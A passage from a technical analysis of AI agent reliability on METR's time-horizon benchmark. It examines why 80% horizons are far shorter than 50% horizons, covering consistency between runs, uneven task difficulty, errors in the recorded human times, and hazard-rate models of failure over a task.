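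Paraphrasing could still make a task with a p of zero solvable. The nearest evidence comes from Nguyen, who ran the small coding agent on 231 tasks with five versions of the technical formatting around the prompt. For example, one version removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, and another used a different template. With four runs of each version, the agent had 20 attempts at every task. It never solved 135 tasks and always solved 13. None of the formatting changes had a detectable effect on the average success rate. However, Nguyen didn't change the wording of the tasks, so this doesn't show whether rephrasing the instructions would affect success.

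The measure of consistency explains more of the disagreement. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, with each p estimated from the five runs. Their final version acknowledges four readers who found a mistake in the calculation as an earlier preprint had stated it, so consistency figures quoted from that preprint may be wrong. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if p is one half. Multiplying out the square gives

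outcome consistency = 1 − 4E[p(1 − p)]

which is 1 minus four times the within-task variance. Writing m for the average success rate, as before, and substituting the ICC gives

outcome consistency = 1 − 4(1 − ICC) × m(1 − m)

When the mean success rate m is one half, outcome consistency equals the ICC. When m is near 0 or 1, outcome consistency is high regardless of the ICC. For example, an agent with a 10% chance of success on every task has an ICC of 0 but an outcome consistency of 0.64, because it nearly always fails. Outcome consistency therefore depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it.

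The last two columns of the table follow from the between-task variances and ICCs that Mustahsan and colleagues report for GAIA.

| GAIA level | Model | Average success | ICC | Within-task variance | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.078 | 0.69 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.044 | 0.83 |
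| 1 (easiest) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.054 | 0.78 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.064 | 0.74 |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.094 | 0.62 |

On the hardest questions, GPT-5 has twice GPT-4o's ICC, and Mustahsan and colleagues call it much more consistent. By the Princeton measure it is much less consistent, scoring 0.62 to GPT-4o's 0.83. Both results are correct. GPT-4o fails nearly everything, so its runs rarely disagree, but its few successes don't reliably fall on the same questions. GPT-5 succeeds far more often, and it is easier to predict which questions it will get right, but there are also more questions that it gets right on some runs and wrong on others.

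Rabanser and colleagues report a pattern on GAIA that fits this explanation. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily as questions got harder, although they had expected it to be lowest at medium difficulty. In the table, GPT-4o's outcome consistency rises with difficulty because its success rate ends up near zero, and GPT-5's falls as its success rate drops from 62% to 44%. The same effect could make small models look consistent, since a model that fails most tasks would score high on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, which may also be true.

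Estimating p from five runs raises the scores slightly, so it can't explain why the scores are low. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average with five runs per task, although its true outcome consistency is 0.

The two sides are also describing different tasks. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the study, stresses that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently, which concerns only tasks with at least one success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 operations research problems at least once and only 14 of those every time. The small coding agent solved 45 tasks at least once and 10 of those in all eight runs. Yet each agent got the same result in every run on about 70% of all its tasks, because the tasks it never solved also count as consistent. An agent that has solved a task once should not be expected to solve it every time, even if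 most of its failures are on tasks it can never solve.

The type of task probably explains part of the difference. The Princeton agents browsed the web for GAIA and talked to simulated customers for τ-bench, a customer service test that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Web pages and customers' replies may differ between runs, which is less of a problem with METR's fixed environments. But task type can't be the main explanation, since Mustahsan and colleagues also used GAIA and found GPT-5 fairly consistent from question to question.

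Most of the conflict therefore disappears once the results are on the same scale. The rest is partly due to different standards. Rabanser and colleagues take theirs from fields such as aviation, where regulators require flight-critical software to behave identically every time. An outcome consistency of 0.7 is low by that standard, but far above the 0 that random failure would produce at a 50% success rate.

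The FRAMES results support their warning that better models are not automatically more consistent. With web search, GPT-5 answered 77% of attempts correctly and GPT-4o 64%, but GPT-5 had a lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74) and lower outcome consistency (about 0.64 against 0.75). The comparison covers only 50 questions and two models from the same developer, so it doesn't establish a trend.

### Succeeding four times out of four

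Rabanser and colleagues note that the measure pass^k also comes from τ-bench. It suits customer service, where an agent has to issue refunds correctly every time. A later audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

A wrong answer key can make a capable agent fail a task every time, so some consistent failures come from errors in the benchmark. Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' success rates substantially but did not reliably raise their consistency. This can happen because outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², is 1 whether an agent always fails a task (p = 0) or always succeeds (p = 1). If correcting a task takes an agent from always failing to always succeeding, pass^k improves but outcome consistency stays the same.

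An evaluator could apply the same requirement to time horizons by asking at what task length an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. The answer depends heavily on how failures are distributed. Take GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and its slope of 0.81:

- If failures are random, p⁴ has to be 0.5, so p has to be 0.84. GPT-5's success curve reaches that level at about 18 minutes, nearly eight times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon.
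- If failures are fixed, a task that succeeds once succeeds every time, and the horizon stays at 137 minutes.
- If the ICC is 2/3 at every length and p follows a beta distribution, the average success rate has to be 64%. The curve reaches that at about 66 minutes, roughly half the ordinary horizon.

A four-run horizon would therefore separate the readings much better than the 80% horizon, which is 25 minutes in all three cases.

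### The results side by side

The table below gives the share of tasks with each kind of result. The last column gives the mixed share expected if every task in that row had the same chance of success. For METR's full data, it instead gives the mixed share that the success curve predicts from how long the tasks take humans. The number of runs differs between rows, so each mixed share is best compared with the expected share beside it, not with other rows.

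| Agent and tasks | Source | Runs per task | Always succeeded | Never succeeded | Mixed | Mixed share expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours | METR | Usually 6 | About 1/3 | About 1/3 | About 1/3 | 97% (for 6 runs) |
| 26 models, 228 tasks of all lengths | Nguyen and Fithian | Varies | 83% together with "never" | 83% together with "always" | 17% | About 40% |
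| Small coding agent, 128 tasks | Nguyen | 8 | 8% | 65% | 27% | 82% |
| Small coding agent, 48 tasks | Nguyen | 6 | 10% | 71% | 19% | 75% |
| Small coding agent, 231 tasks, five prompt formats | Nguyen | 20 | 6% | 58% | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 107 operations research problems | Li and colleagues | 3 | 13% | 56% | 31% | 59% |

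## How much of the gap comes from uneven difficulty among tasks of equal length?

METR rates all five of its RE-Bench tasks at eight hours of human time. In figures METR published in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on every run of one task, half the runs of another, a quarter of the runs of each of two others, and none of the runs of the last. Differences like these make the success curve shallower, which widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

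### An agent with no randomness

Suppose an agent gets the same result on a task every time. As in the fixed reading, it succeeds if a task's effective length, t·e^ε, is below h. This time, let ε, the mismatch between difficulty for people and difficulty for the agent, follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. (In this section σ is a standard deviation, not the logistic function.) The share of tasks of human time t that the agent can do is

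Φ((log h − log t)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Since Φ(0) = 0.5, the 50% horizon is h. Since Φ(0.84) = 0.8, the 80% horizon is where

log t = log h − 0.84σ

t = h·exp(−0.84σ)

With σ = 2, the 80% horizon is 5.4 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is very close to GPT-5's gap of 5.5. The gap of 10.7 that METR first reported for Opus 4.5 needs a σ of about 2.8. Uneven difficulty can therefore produce the whole gap without any randomness, but only if difficulty varies widely. With σ = 2, about a third of tasks are effectively more than seven times longer or shorter for the agent than for a person, and with σ = 2.8 that factor is about 16.

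### Adding randomness between runs

Real agents also vary from run to run. To include this, let each run change the log of the effective length by a further random amount, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. A task's p now falls gradually from 1 to 0 as its effective length increases, instead of dropping all at once. Independent normal variances add, so the average success rate at human time t is

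Φ((log h − log t)/√(σ² + τ²))

and the 80% horizon is h·exp(−0.84√(σ² + τ²)). Both kinds of variation flatten the curve in the same way, and the curve reveals only their total. For GPT-5, √(σ² + τ²) has to be about 2.03.

Agreement between runs of the same task shows how to divide that total. At the 50% horizon, a standard result for correlated normal variables gives the chance that two runs of a task both succeed as 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, where r = σ²/(σ² + τ²). It follows that

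ICC = (2/π) arcsin(r)

The table applies this to a gap of 5.5. The last two columns show how wide the gap would be if only one kind of variation remained.

| ICC at the 50% horizon | σ | τ | Gap from uneven difficulty alone | Gap from randomness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.03 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 1/3 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.10 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.91 | 0.67 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
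| 1 | 2.03 | 0 | 5.5 | 1 |

Most of GPT-5's gap comes from uneven difficulty among tasks of the same length. Its repeated runs on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours imply an ICC of about 0.7. If that is right, eliminating run-to-run randomness would narrow the gap only from 5.5 to 5.0, while making all tasks of the same length equally hard would narrow it to 1.8. Even if the ICC were 0.5, uneven difficulty alone would produce a gap of 4.2.

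This calculation assumes that σ and τ are the same at every task length and that difficulty is normally distributed. Neither assumption is quite true of METR's tasks. The calculation also counts errors in the recorded human completion times as uneven difficulty. If METR records a two-hour task as taking 30 minutes, the task will look unusually hard for its length.

Tasks of equal length may differ so much in difficulty because a task is about as hard as its hardest step. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* turns this idea into a simple model. Each task gets n random numbers for the difficulty of its steps, and longer tasks get more. The agent gets m random numbers and succeeds if its largest is higher than the task's largest. All n + m numbers are equally likely to be the largest, so the agent's chance of success is m/(n + m). This is METR's formula with a slope of 1, which makes the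 50% horizon four times as long as the 80% horizon.

The same formula holds whether or not the numbers change between runs. If the agent and the task both get newly drawn numbers for every run, the ICC at the 50% horizon is 0. If only the agent does, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the ICC is 1/3. If both keep the same numbers, the ICC is 1. GPT-5's ICC of 0.7 suggests that much of what decides success, in the agent as well as the task, stays the same between runs.

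### Typical and marginal horizons

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an agent's 80% horizon can be defined in two ways, which Moss (2026) calls typical and marginal in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The typical 80% horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of success on a randomly chosen task of that length. In the formulas above, only the marginal horizon includes σ. With an ICC of 0.7, GPT-5's typical 80% horizon would be about 78 minutes and its marginal one 25 minutes.

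At success rates above 50%, the marginal horizon is the shorter of the two, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing an average task, an easier task can raise that chance by at most 10 percentage points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 90. At 50% the gains and losses cancel, so the two horizons are equal. Moss argues that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, since someone with a new task doesn't know whether it is harder than average.

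Moss estimated both from METR's data using item response theory, a method developed for school exams. It estimates students' abilities and questions' difficulties together, so that a student isn't penalised for getting a hard exam. Here the agents are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. In the model, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a person, plus a random amount specific to that task. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task that takes a person about 4.7 times as long.

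| Agent | METR's 80% horizon | Moss's typical horizon | Moss's marginal horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 minutes | 21.1 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 minutes | 110 minutes | 5 minutes |

The Opus 4.5 figures are approximate and come from a reply to Moss by METR's Thomas Kwa, first author of the original time-horizon paper. METR's 42-minute figure is for the newer task suite. Moss took METR's method to measure roughly the typical horizon, and concluded that METR was overstating what agents can do with 80% reliability by about a factor of ten.

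### Is METR's 80% horizon ten times too long?

Kwa replied that METR's curve is closer to the marginal one. METR fits it to every run of every task at each length, including the unusually hard tasks, and never calculates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, similarly argued that a model that includes task difficulty explicitly has to average over it afterwards, while a curve fitted to the pooled results already reflects difficulty in its slope. Moss then accepted that it was wrong to call METR's horizon typical, but doubted that it was marginal either, because METR doesn't average over task difficulty in this way.

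Kwa and Barry are right about this. Pooled results estimate the average, or "marginal", success rate at each length, so METR's curve only needs the right shape to fit that average. In the normal model above, averaging over tasks turns a steep curve into a shallower one of the same shape, so fitting the shallower curve directly gives the same answer.

Barry suspected that Moss's marginal horizons are so much shorter than METR's because of errors in the human times. The estimates METR uses for untimed tasks are often well off. Barry recalled hearing that, on tasks with both an estimate and timings, only about 60% of the estimates came within a factor of three of the average timing. Moss's model treats every recorded time as exact, so it counts these errors as differences in difficulty. Barry's own model handled timed and estimated tasks separately and defined the horizon using only the timed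 ones. Its marginal 80% horizons for recent agents were about twice as long as METR's. Barry thought this came partly from his choice of data, since his 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too.

Errors in the human times can't account for most of the difference, though, because even Moss's full estimate of uneven difficulty is too small. A multiplier of 4.7 gives σ = log 4.7, or 1.55. If tasks of equal length differed only in this way, the typical horizon could be at most exp(0.84 × 1.55), or 3.7, times the marginal one. In Moss's results, it is 26 times as long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22 times as long for Opus 4.5.

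A more likely cause is that Moss also gives each task its own slope. On a task with a very shallow slope, an agent's chance of success stays near 50% even if the task is far below the agent's ability. If a third of tasks were like that, the average success rate could not exceed about 83%, and it would reach 80% only on very short tasks. Barry noted that the average must also account for slopes that vary by task, but neither he nor Moss reported how much this variation contributes.

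A more direct test is how often agents succeed on tasks of each length. One of the alternative curves Barry tried for METR in March was a local regression, which estimates the success rate at each length from the half of the data nearest to it and doesn't assume any overall shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, this success rate falls to 80% at about 1 hour 7 minutes, close to METR's figure of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Moss had put the 80% horizon of the best agents at roughly 6 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out after the agents in Moss's main analysis, but METR's 80% horizon less than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the newer agent can't explain a tenfold difference.

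METR's 80% horizons may therefore be too short by up to a factor of two, if Barry's estimates are right and the goal is a horizon based on accurate human times. They are not too long by a factor of ten. Whether accurate human times are the right basis depends on how the horizon will be used. A manager who guesses that a job would take a person an hour will often be wrong too, so a horizon that includes such errors may better predict whether an agent will succeed.

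### Errors in the human times

In his March note for METR, Barry measured these errors more carefully. Using tasks that several people had completed, he estimated that 80% of single timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Using tasks with both an estimate and a timing, he found that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. On the log scale, these are standard deviations of 0.78 and 1.05. Averaging several timings reduces the error, so the main problem is the tasks nobody has timed. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate rather than a timing. The share is much higher among the longest tasks, and Barry thought only about 5 in 30 of those had been timed.

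These errors flatten the curve in the same way as σ and τ, but they are too small to fully explain the differences. GPT-5's gap implies a total variance of 2.03², or 4.1. If every human time were only an estimate, the errors would account for 1.05², or 1.1, of that. Subtracting this would narrow GPT-5's gap from 5.5 to 4.3.

Timing errors may also not follow the log-normal distribution Barry used. Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who added timing errors to Moss's model, found that very large errors are more common than that distribution predicts. Increasing the assumed error in the estimated times from 0.8 to 1.25 on the log scale changed Korenblit's results little.

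The effect is larger for agents whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which inflates the best agents' 50% horizons. To correct for this, Barry added noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and its 80% horizon rose by 9%. Together these changes cut the gap between them from a factor of about 10 to 6.

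Barry warns against relying on the exact numbers. When he added as much noise as he thought the data already contained, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a subtler problem. The correction assumes that recorded times scatter around the true length, as they do when METR times a few people. Sometimes the true lengths scatter around the recorded time instead, for example if a researcher gives several tasks the same round figure. Extrapolation then removes too much, and researchers can't detect the mistake from the trend, which looks similar in both cases. In Zhao's example, the excess was 5.5% or 9.9%, depending on the size of the errors, though that example concerns agreement between repeated runs, not the gap itself.

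### Short tasks and the choice of curve

Barry's note also shows how much of the gap depends on METR's choice of a logistic curve. A few failures on very short tasks can make that curve much shallower. Barry tries one alternative that caps the chance of success at 99.5%, reasoning that people also fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Another gives all agents the same slope, and a third uses a Weibull curve, which comes from the study of survival times. The gaps below are calculated from the horizons Barry reports for Opus 4.6.

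| Curve | Gap using recorded human times | Gap after correcting for errors in them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 10.3 | 6.0 |
| Logistic capped at 99.5% | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Logistic with one slope for all agents | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Weibull | 9.9 | 5.5 |

The curve with a common slope deserves the most weight. Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and used each method to predict how the agent would do on it, and the common slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with their own tests, and the common slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures. A common slope gives every agent the same gap, here about fivefold. The other methods give similar gaps for Opus 4.6 once the human times are corrected. This suggests that the newest agents' tenfold gaps come largely from noisy data near the end of the suite, not from these agents being more uneven or erratic than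 GPT-5.

A few tasks can make a large difference to these estimates. On the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always complete, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 86% to 100% of runs. When Barry left out all the public tasks, which include RE-Bench, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Its 80% horizon fell by less, so the ratio between the two narrowed from 10.3 to about 8.4. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the 50% horizon fell because Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation problems, which make up most of METR's public eight-hour tasks. He regards the choice of tasks as a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of method.

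### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

So far σ has been the same for tasks of every length. Nguyen and Fithian drop this assumption in their preferred model, Model 2. It gives each task a difficulty made up of three parts:

difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The function f describes how average difficulty changes with human time, using a flexible curve that can only rise or stay level. Similar tasks share a family effect, and each task also has its own task effect. Both effects are random, and their spread can change with task length. An agent's chance of success depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, with the same slope for all agents. To get a marginal horizon, Nguyen and Fithian explicitly average the chance of success over all the difficulties that a new task from a new family might have.

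Across the suite, human time predicts difficulty well, except between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range f is almost flat but individual tasks still vary widely, so nearly all the variation in difficulty is between tasks of similar length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch matters most for six agents from around the time of GPT-4, whose 50% horizons are between 2 and 15 minutes. Model 2 changes some of these horizons by more than METR's margins of error. For the strongest agents, Model 2's success curves are nearly the same as those of a simple logistic fit with a common slope. This is further evidence against Moss's much shorter horizons, because Model 2 includes the averaging that Moss thought METR's method lacked.

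*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found a straighter relationship between difficulty and human time. It estimated difficulty from agents' results on METR's original 170 tasks and several other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, difficulty explained 81% of the variance in the log of human time. Difficulty could still vary a lot among tasks of equal length, because METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, and a trend across such a wide range can be strong despite that variation. If the natural log of human time has a standard deviation of 3, for example, the unexplained 19% of the variance leaves a standard deviation of 1.3, or a factor of 3.7 in human time. Liu and colleagues also recorded only whether an agent succeeded on at least half its runs of a task, so their results can't separate consistent failures from occasional ones.

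### Tasks outside METR's suite

Human time predicts difficulty for agents less well in some other kinds of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on everyday on-screen computer tasks. Its annotators estimated how hard each task would be for people based on how long it would take. Of the tasks they rated hard, 76.3% were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks they rated easy. Short, routine tasks were still hard for agents when they required precise timing or careful checking of the screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the length of a video was too weakly related to the difficulty of questions about it to give a time horizon.

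An agent given a mixture of work should therefore show a wider gap than METR reports. METR found that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are software tasks, with GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, and half are visual tasks, with a horizon 50 times shorter. If the 50% horizon is 5.5 times the 80% horizon within each kind of work, the mixture has a 50% horizon of 19 minutes and an 80% horizon of about a minute and a half. The ratio rises from 5.5 to nearly 13, even though the agent is just as consistent on each task.

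## Does an agent's risk of failure build up as a task goes on?

Uneven difficulty explains much of the width of the gap, but it doesn't explain why success falls as tasks get longer. A natural explanation is that every extra minute gives the agent another chance to make a fatal mistake. How fast that risk builds up would then determine how far the 80% horizon lies below the 50% horizon.

### Ord's half-life

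Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version of this idea. Suppose that an agent that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute, counted in human time. Statisticians call this rate of failure the hazard. With a constant hazard, the chance of success halves over every stretch of a certain length, just as a radioactive sample loses half its atoms in each half-life. The half-life is the agent's 50% horizon, h:

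success rate at length t = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success. Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third (0.322) of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the best model METR had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, 0.25, close enough to 0.322 given the noise in the data.

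Ord reasons that a task consists of many steps and the agent has to get through all of them. If that is right, agents must be poor at recovering from their own mistakes. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* pointed out that agents do recover from small errors. Ord replied that his model was a first approximation and a null hypothesis, and that he expected a better model to beat it eventually.

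In its pure form, the constant-hazard model gives too narrow a gap between the two horizons. It makes the 50% horizon 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every agent, while Kwa and colleagues found four to six times. The model also implies that agents fail at random, but GPT-5's repeated runs on the same task have the same outcome far too often for that.

### The case for a declining hazard

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time:

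success rate at length t = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the timescale and κ sets the shape of the curve. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the hazard rises. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. Zhao puts κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 3.1^(1/κ), so a lower κ produces a wider gap. The ratio is 3.5 when κ is 0.9 and 6.6 when κ is 0.6. GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 corresponds to a κ of about 0.66, so the Weibull curve can match the gaps that a constant hazard could not.

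Ord concluded that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that got through the first hour of a task would be less likely to fail in the second. The agent would do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones.

He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had much the same κ as other models, since its long 50% horizon and unremarkable 80% horizon should have meant a lower one. Hamilton also found that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves are similar in the middle but differ greatly at high reliability, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible, but he thought the 99% horizon was deeply uncertain.

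### How the average hazard can fall when no task's hazard does

The hazard that Hamilton estimated is an average over many tasks, and that average can decline even if the hazard is constant within every task. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) shows this with an imaginary medical trial in which half the patients have an undiscovered genetic risk. To apply the same numbers to tasks, suppose that half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.5 per hour of human time, and half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour.

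| Hours of human time | Success rate on hard tasks | Success rate on easy tasks | Average success rate | Hard tasks as a share of successes | Average hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 61% | 90% | 76% | 40% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 37% | 82% | 59% | 31% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 8% | 61% | 34% | 12% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1% | 37% | 19% | 2% | 0.11 |

The average hazard halved in the first five hours because the hard tasks dropped out, leaving mostly easy ones among those the agent had not yet failed. Someone who saw only the average success rates would wrongly conclude that the agent's hazard on each task had halved. The same arithmetic applies to METR's curve, because it averages over hard and easy tasks at every length. This is true even though no tasks drop out of METR's suite, where each task has a single length and the agent either completes it or does not.

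Demographers have known for decades that a group's average risk can fall without any member's risk falling. Former prisoners become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free, but Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, noted that this need not mean that any of them is reforming. One group might have a constant high risk and another a constant low risk, with most of the high-risk group reoffending soon after release. The average can fall even while individual risks are rising. In another of their examples, 95% of couples have a steadily growing risk of divorce and 5% have none. The divorce rate rises at first, then falls once most of the couples at risk have separated.

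Ord had noted this problem in a footnote to his first paper, in 2025. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, he wrote, the combined curve will seem to have a declining hazard even if the hazard is constant for every task. He raised the same possibility for people, whose success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. A mixture of skilled and less skilled people could produce that pattern. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would be below 1% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) He doesn't return to the footnote in his 2026 post.

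Tasks of equal length differ widely in difficulty, so this selection effect must be present in METR's data. It is unclear whether the effect accounts for all of the apparent decline.

### What the success curve can rule out

Zhao worked out exactly how much the curve reveals. In Zhao's model, each task has its own multiplier, Z, which is large for hard tasks and small for easy ones. The chance of success on a task of length t is

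p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

Here k describes the shape of the hazard within a task, not the number of runs as in pass^k. The hazard falls during the task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. The success curve is the average of p over all values of Z.

Zhao proves that this model can produce METR's logistic curve, with slope β, if and only if k is at least β. For a Weibull curve, k must be at least κ. Mixing hard and easy tasks can only make the average curve shallower, so each task's own curve must be at least as steep as the average. It can be steeper by any amount if difficulty varies widely enough.

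Hamilton's κ of 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. Zhao illustrated this by simulating tasks of varied difficulty, each with a constant hazard, and fitting a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted κ was 0.53, so the hazard appeared to fall even though it was constant within every task.

The two horizons provide a quick check. If the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon, β is 1 or less, and the curve is compatible with all three possibilities. If the gap is narrower than fourfold, k must be above 1. Some agents are so close to this boundary that the result depends on how the curve is fitted. METR's published figures for GPT-5 in 2025 give a 5.5-fold gap, while Zhao's fit to the older data gives a β of 1.11 and a 3.5-fold gap. METR's fit used to penalize steep slopes, which may explain part of the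 difference.

### Two successes in a row

Repeated runs can provide information that the curve lacks. If an agent has a constant hazard on each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task means getting through two hours of work at that task's hazard. The chance of doing so is the same as the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same hazard. This is true for both hard and easy tasks, so it is also true for any mixture of them. In the two-group example, the chance of two successes at one hour is (0.61² + 0.90²)/2, or 59%, which matches the table's average success rate for one run at two hours.

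If the hazard rises during a task, making a task longer costs more than repeating it. When k is 2, for example, doubling the length quadruples the total risk, while a second run only doubles it. Making the task √2 times as long is then enough to match the second run. In general,

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k)

Averaging over tasks gives

chance of two successes at length t = S(2^(1/k)·t)

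where S is the success curve for a single run. If each step along the horizontal axis is a doubling of human time, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve moved left by 1/k steps. A shift of one step means a constant hazard. A smaller shift means that the hazard rises within tasks, and a larger one means that it falls.

If every task always succeeds or always fails, the two curves coincide and the shift is zero. The more consistent an agent's results are, the more Zhao's method points to a rising hazard, which is a second way to interpret the agreement between runs that earlier sections measured with the ICC. METR's figures for GPT-5 imply a slope of 0.81. With that slope and constant hazards, Zhao's formulas give an ICC of about 0.45 at the 50% horizon. GPT-5's estimated ICC of 0.7 would need a rising hazard, with a k of about 1.9. With that k, making a particular task 1.8 times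 as long would lower GPT-5's chance of success from 80% to 50%.

A more general result doesn't need the Weibull formula. If the average hazard since the start of a task never rises, doubling the task's length at most doubles the total hazard. Requiring a second successful run at the original length exactly doubles it, so the curve for two successes must lie at least one doubling of task length to the left of the curve for one. A reliably smaller shift therefore rules out both a constant hazard and one that only declines, at least within Zhao's other assumptions.

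### What METR's data show

Zhao applied this test to METR's two public sets of results, one for the original 170 tasks and one for the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. The two share 155 tasks, so the newer set is not an independent replication. For each model, Zhao fitted a logistic curve to the success rates, measured the shift between that curve and the rate of double success, and estimated a 95% confidence interval by resampling whole families of tasks.

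Zhao tried more than 600 combinations of model and method, and none gave an interval for 1/k that was entirely above 1, which would have indicated a declining hazard. Because many of the intervals include 1, Zhao describes this as a failure to find a decline, not as evidence that there is none.

The table covers the leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. An interval entirely below 1 points to a rising hazard, and each entry is the number of models with such an interval out of those with enough data.

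| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks and all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with an estimated human time | Too little data | 0 of 6 |

For the second row, Zhao grouped runs that started close together and compared only runs from different groups. This is a precaution against shared faults such as outages, which give runs the same outcome and so make the hazard wrongly appear to rise. The hazard still appeared to rise for all five leading models in the older release (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max). Their estimated 1/k was between 0.24 and 0.43, or a k between about 2.3 and 4.1. In another preprint, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that requiring four successes in four runs shortens the 50%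 horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. Zhao converts this to a 1/k of 0.61 to 0.63.

The newer results are harder to interpret. They point to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models when Zhao includes all tasks, but for none when Zhao uses only timed tasks or only tasks with estimated times. Some of this change is expected because using fewer tasks widens the intervals. But the median 1/k across all models with enough data also moves towards 1, from 0.66 for all tasks to 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times.

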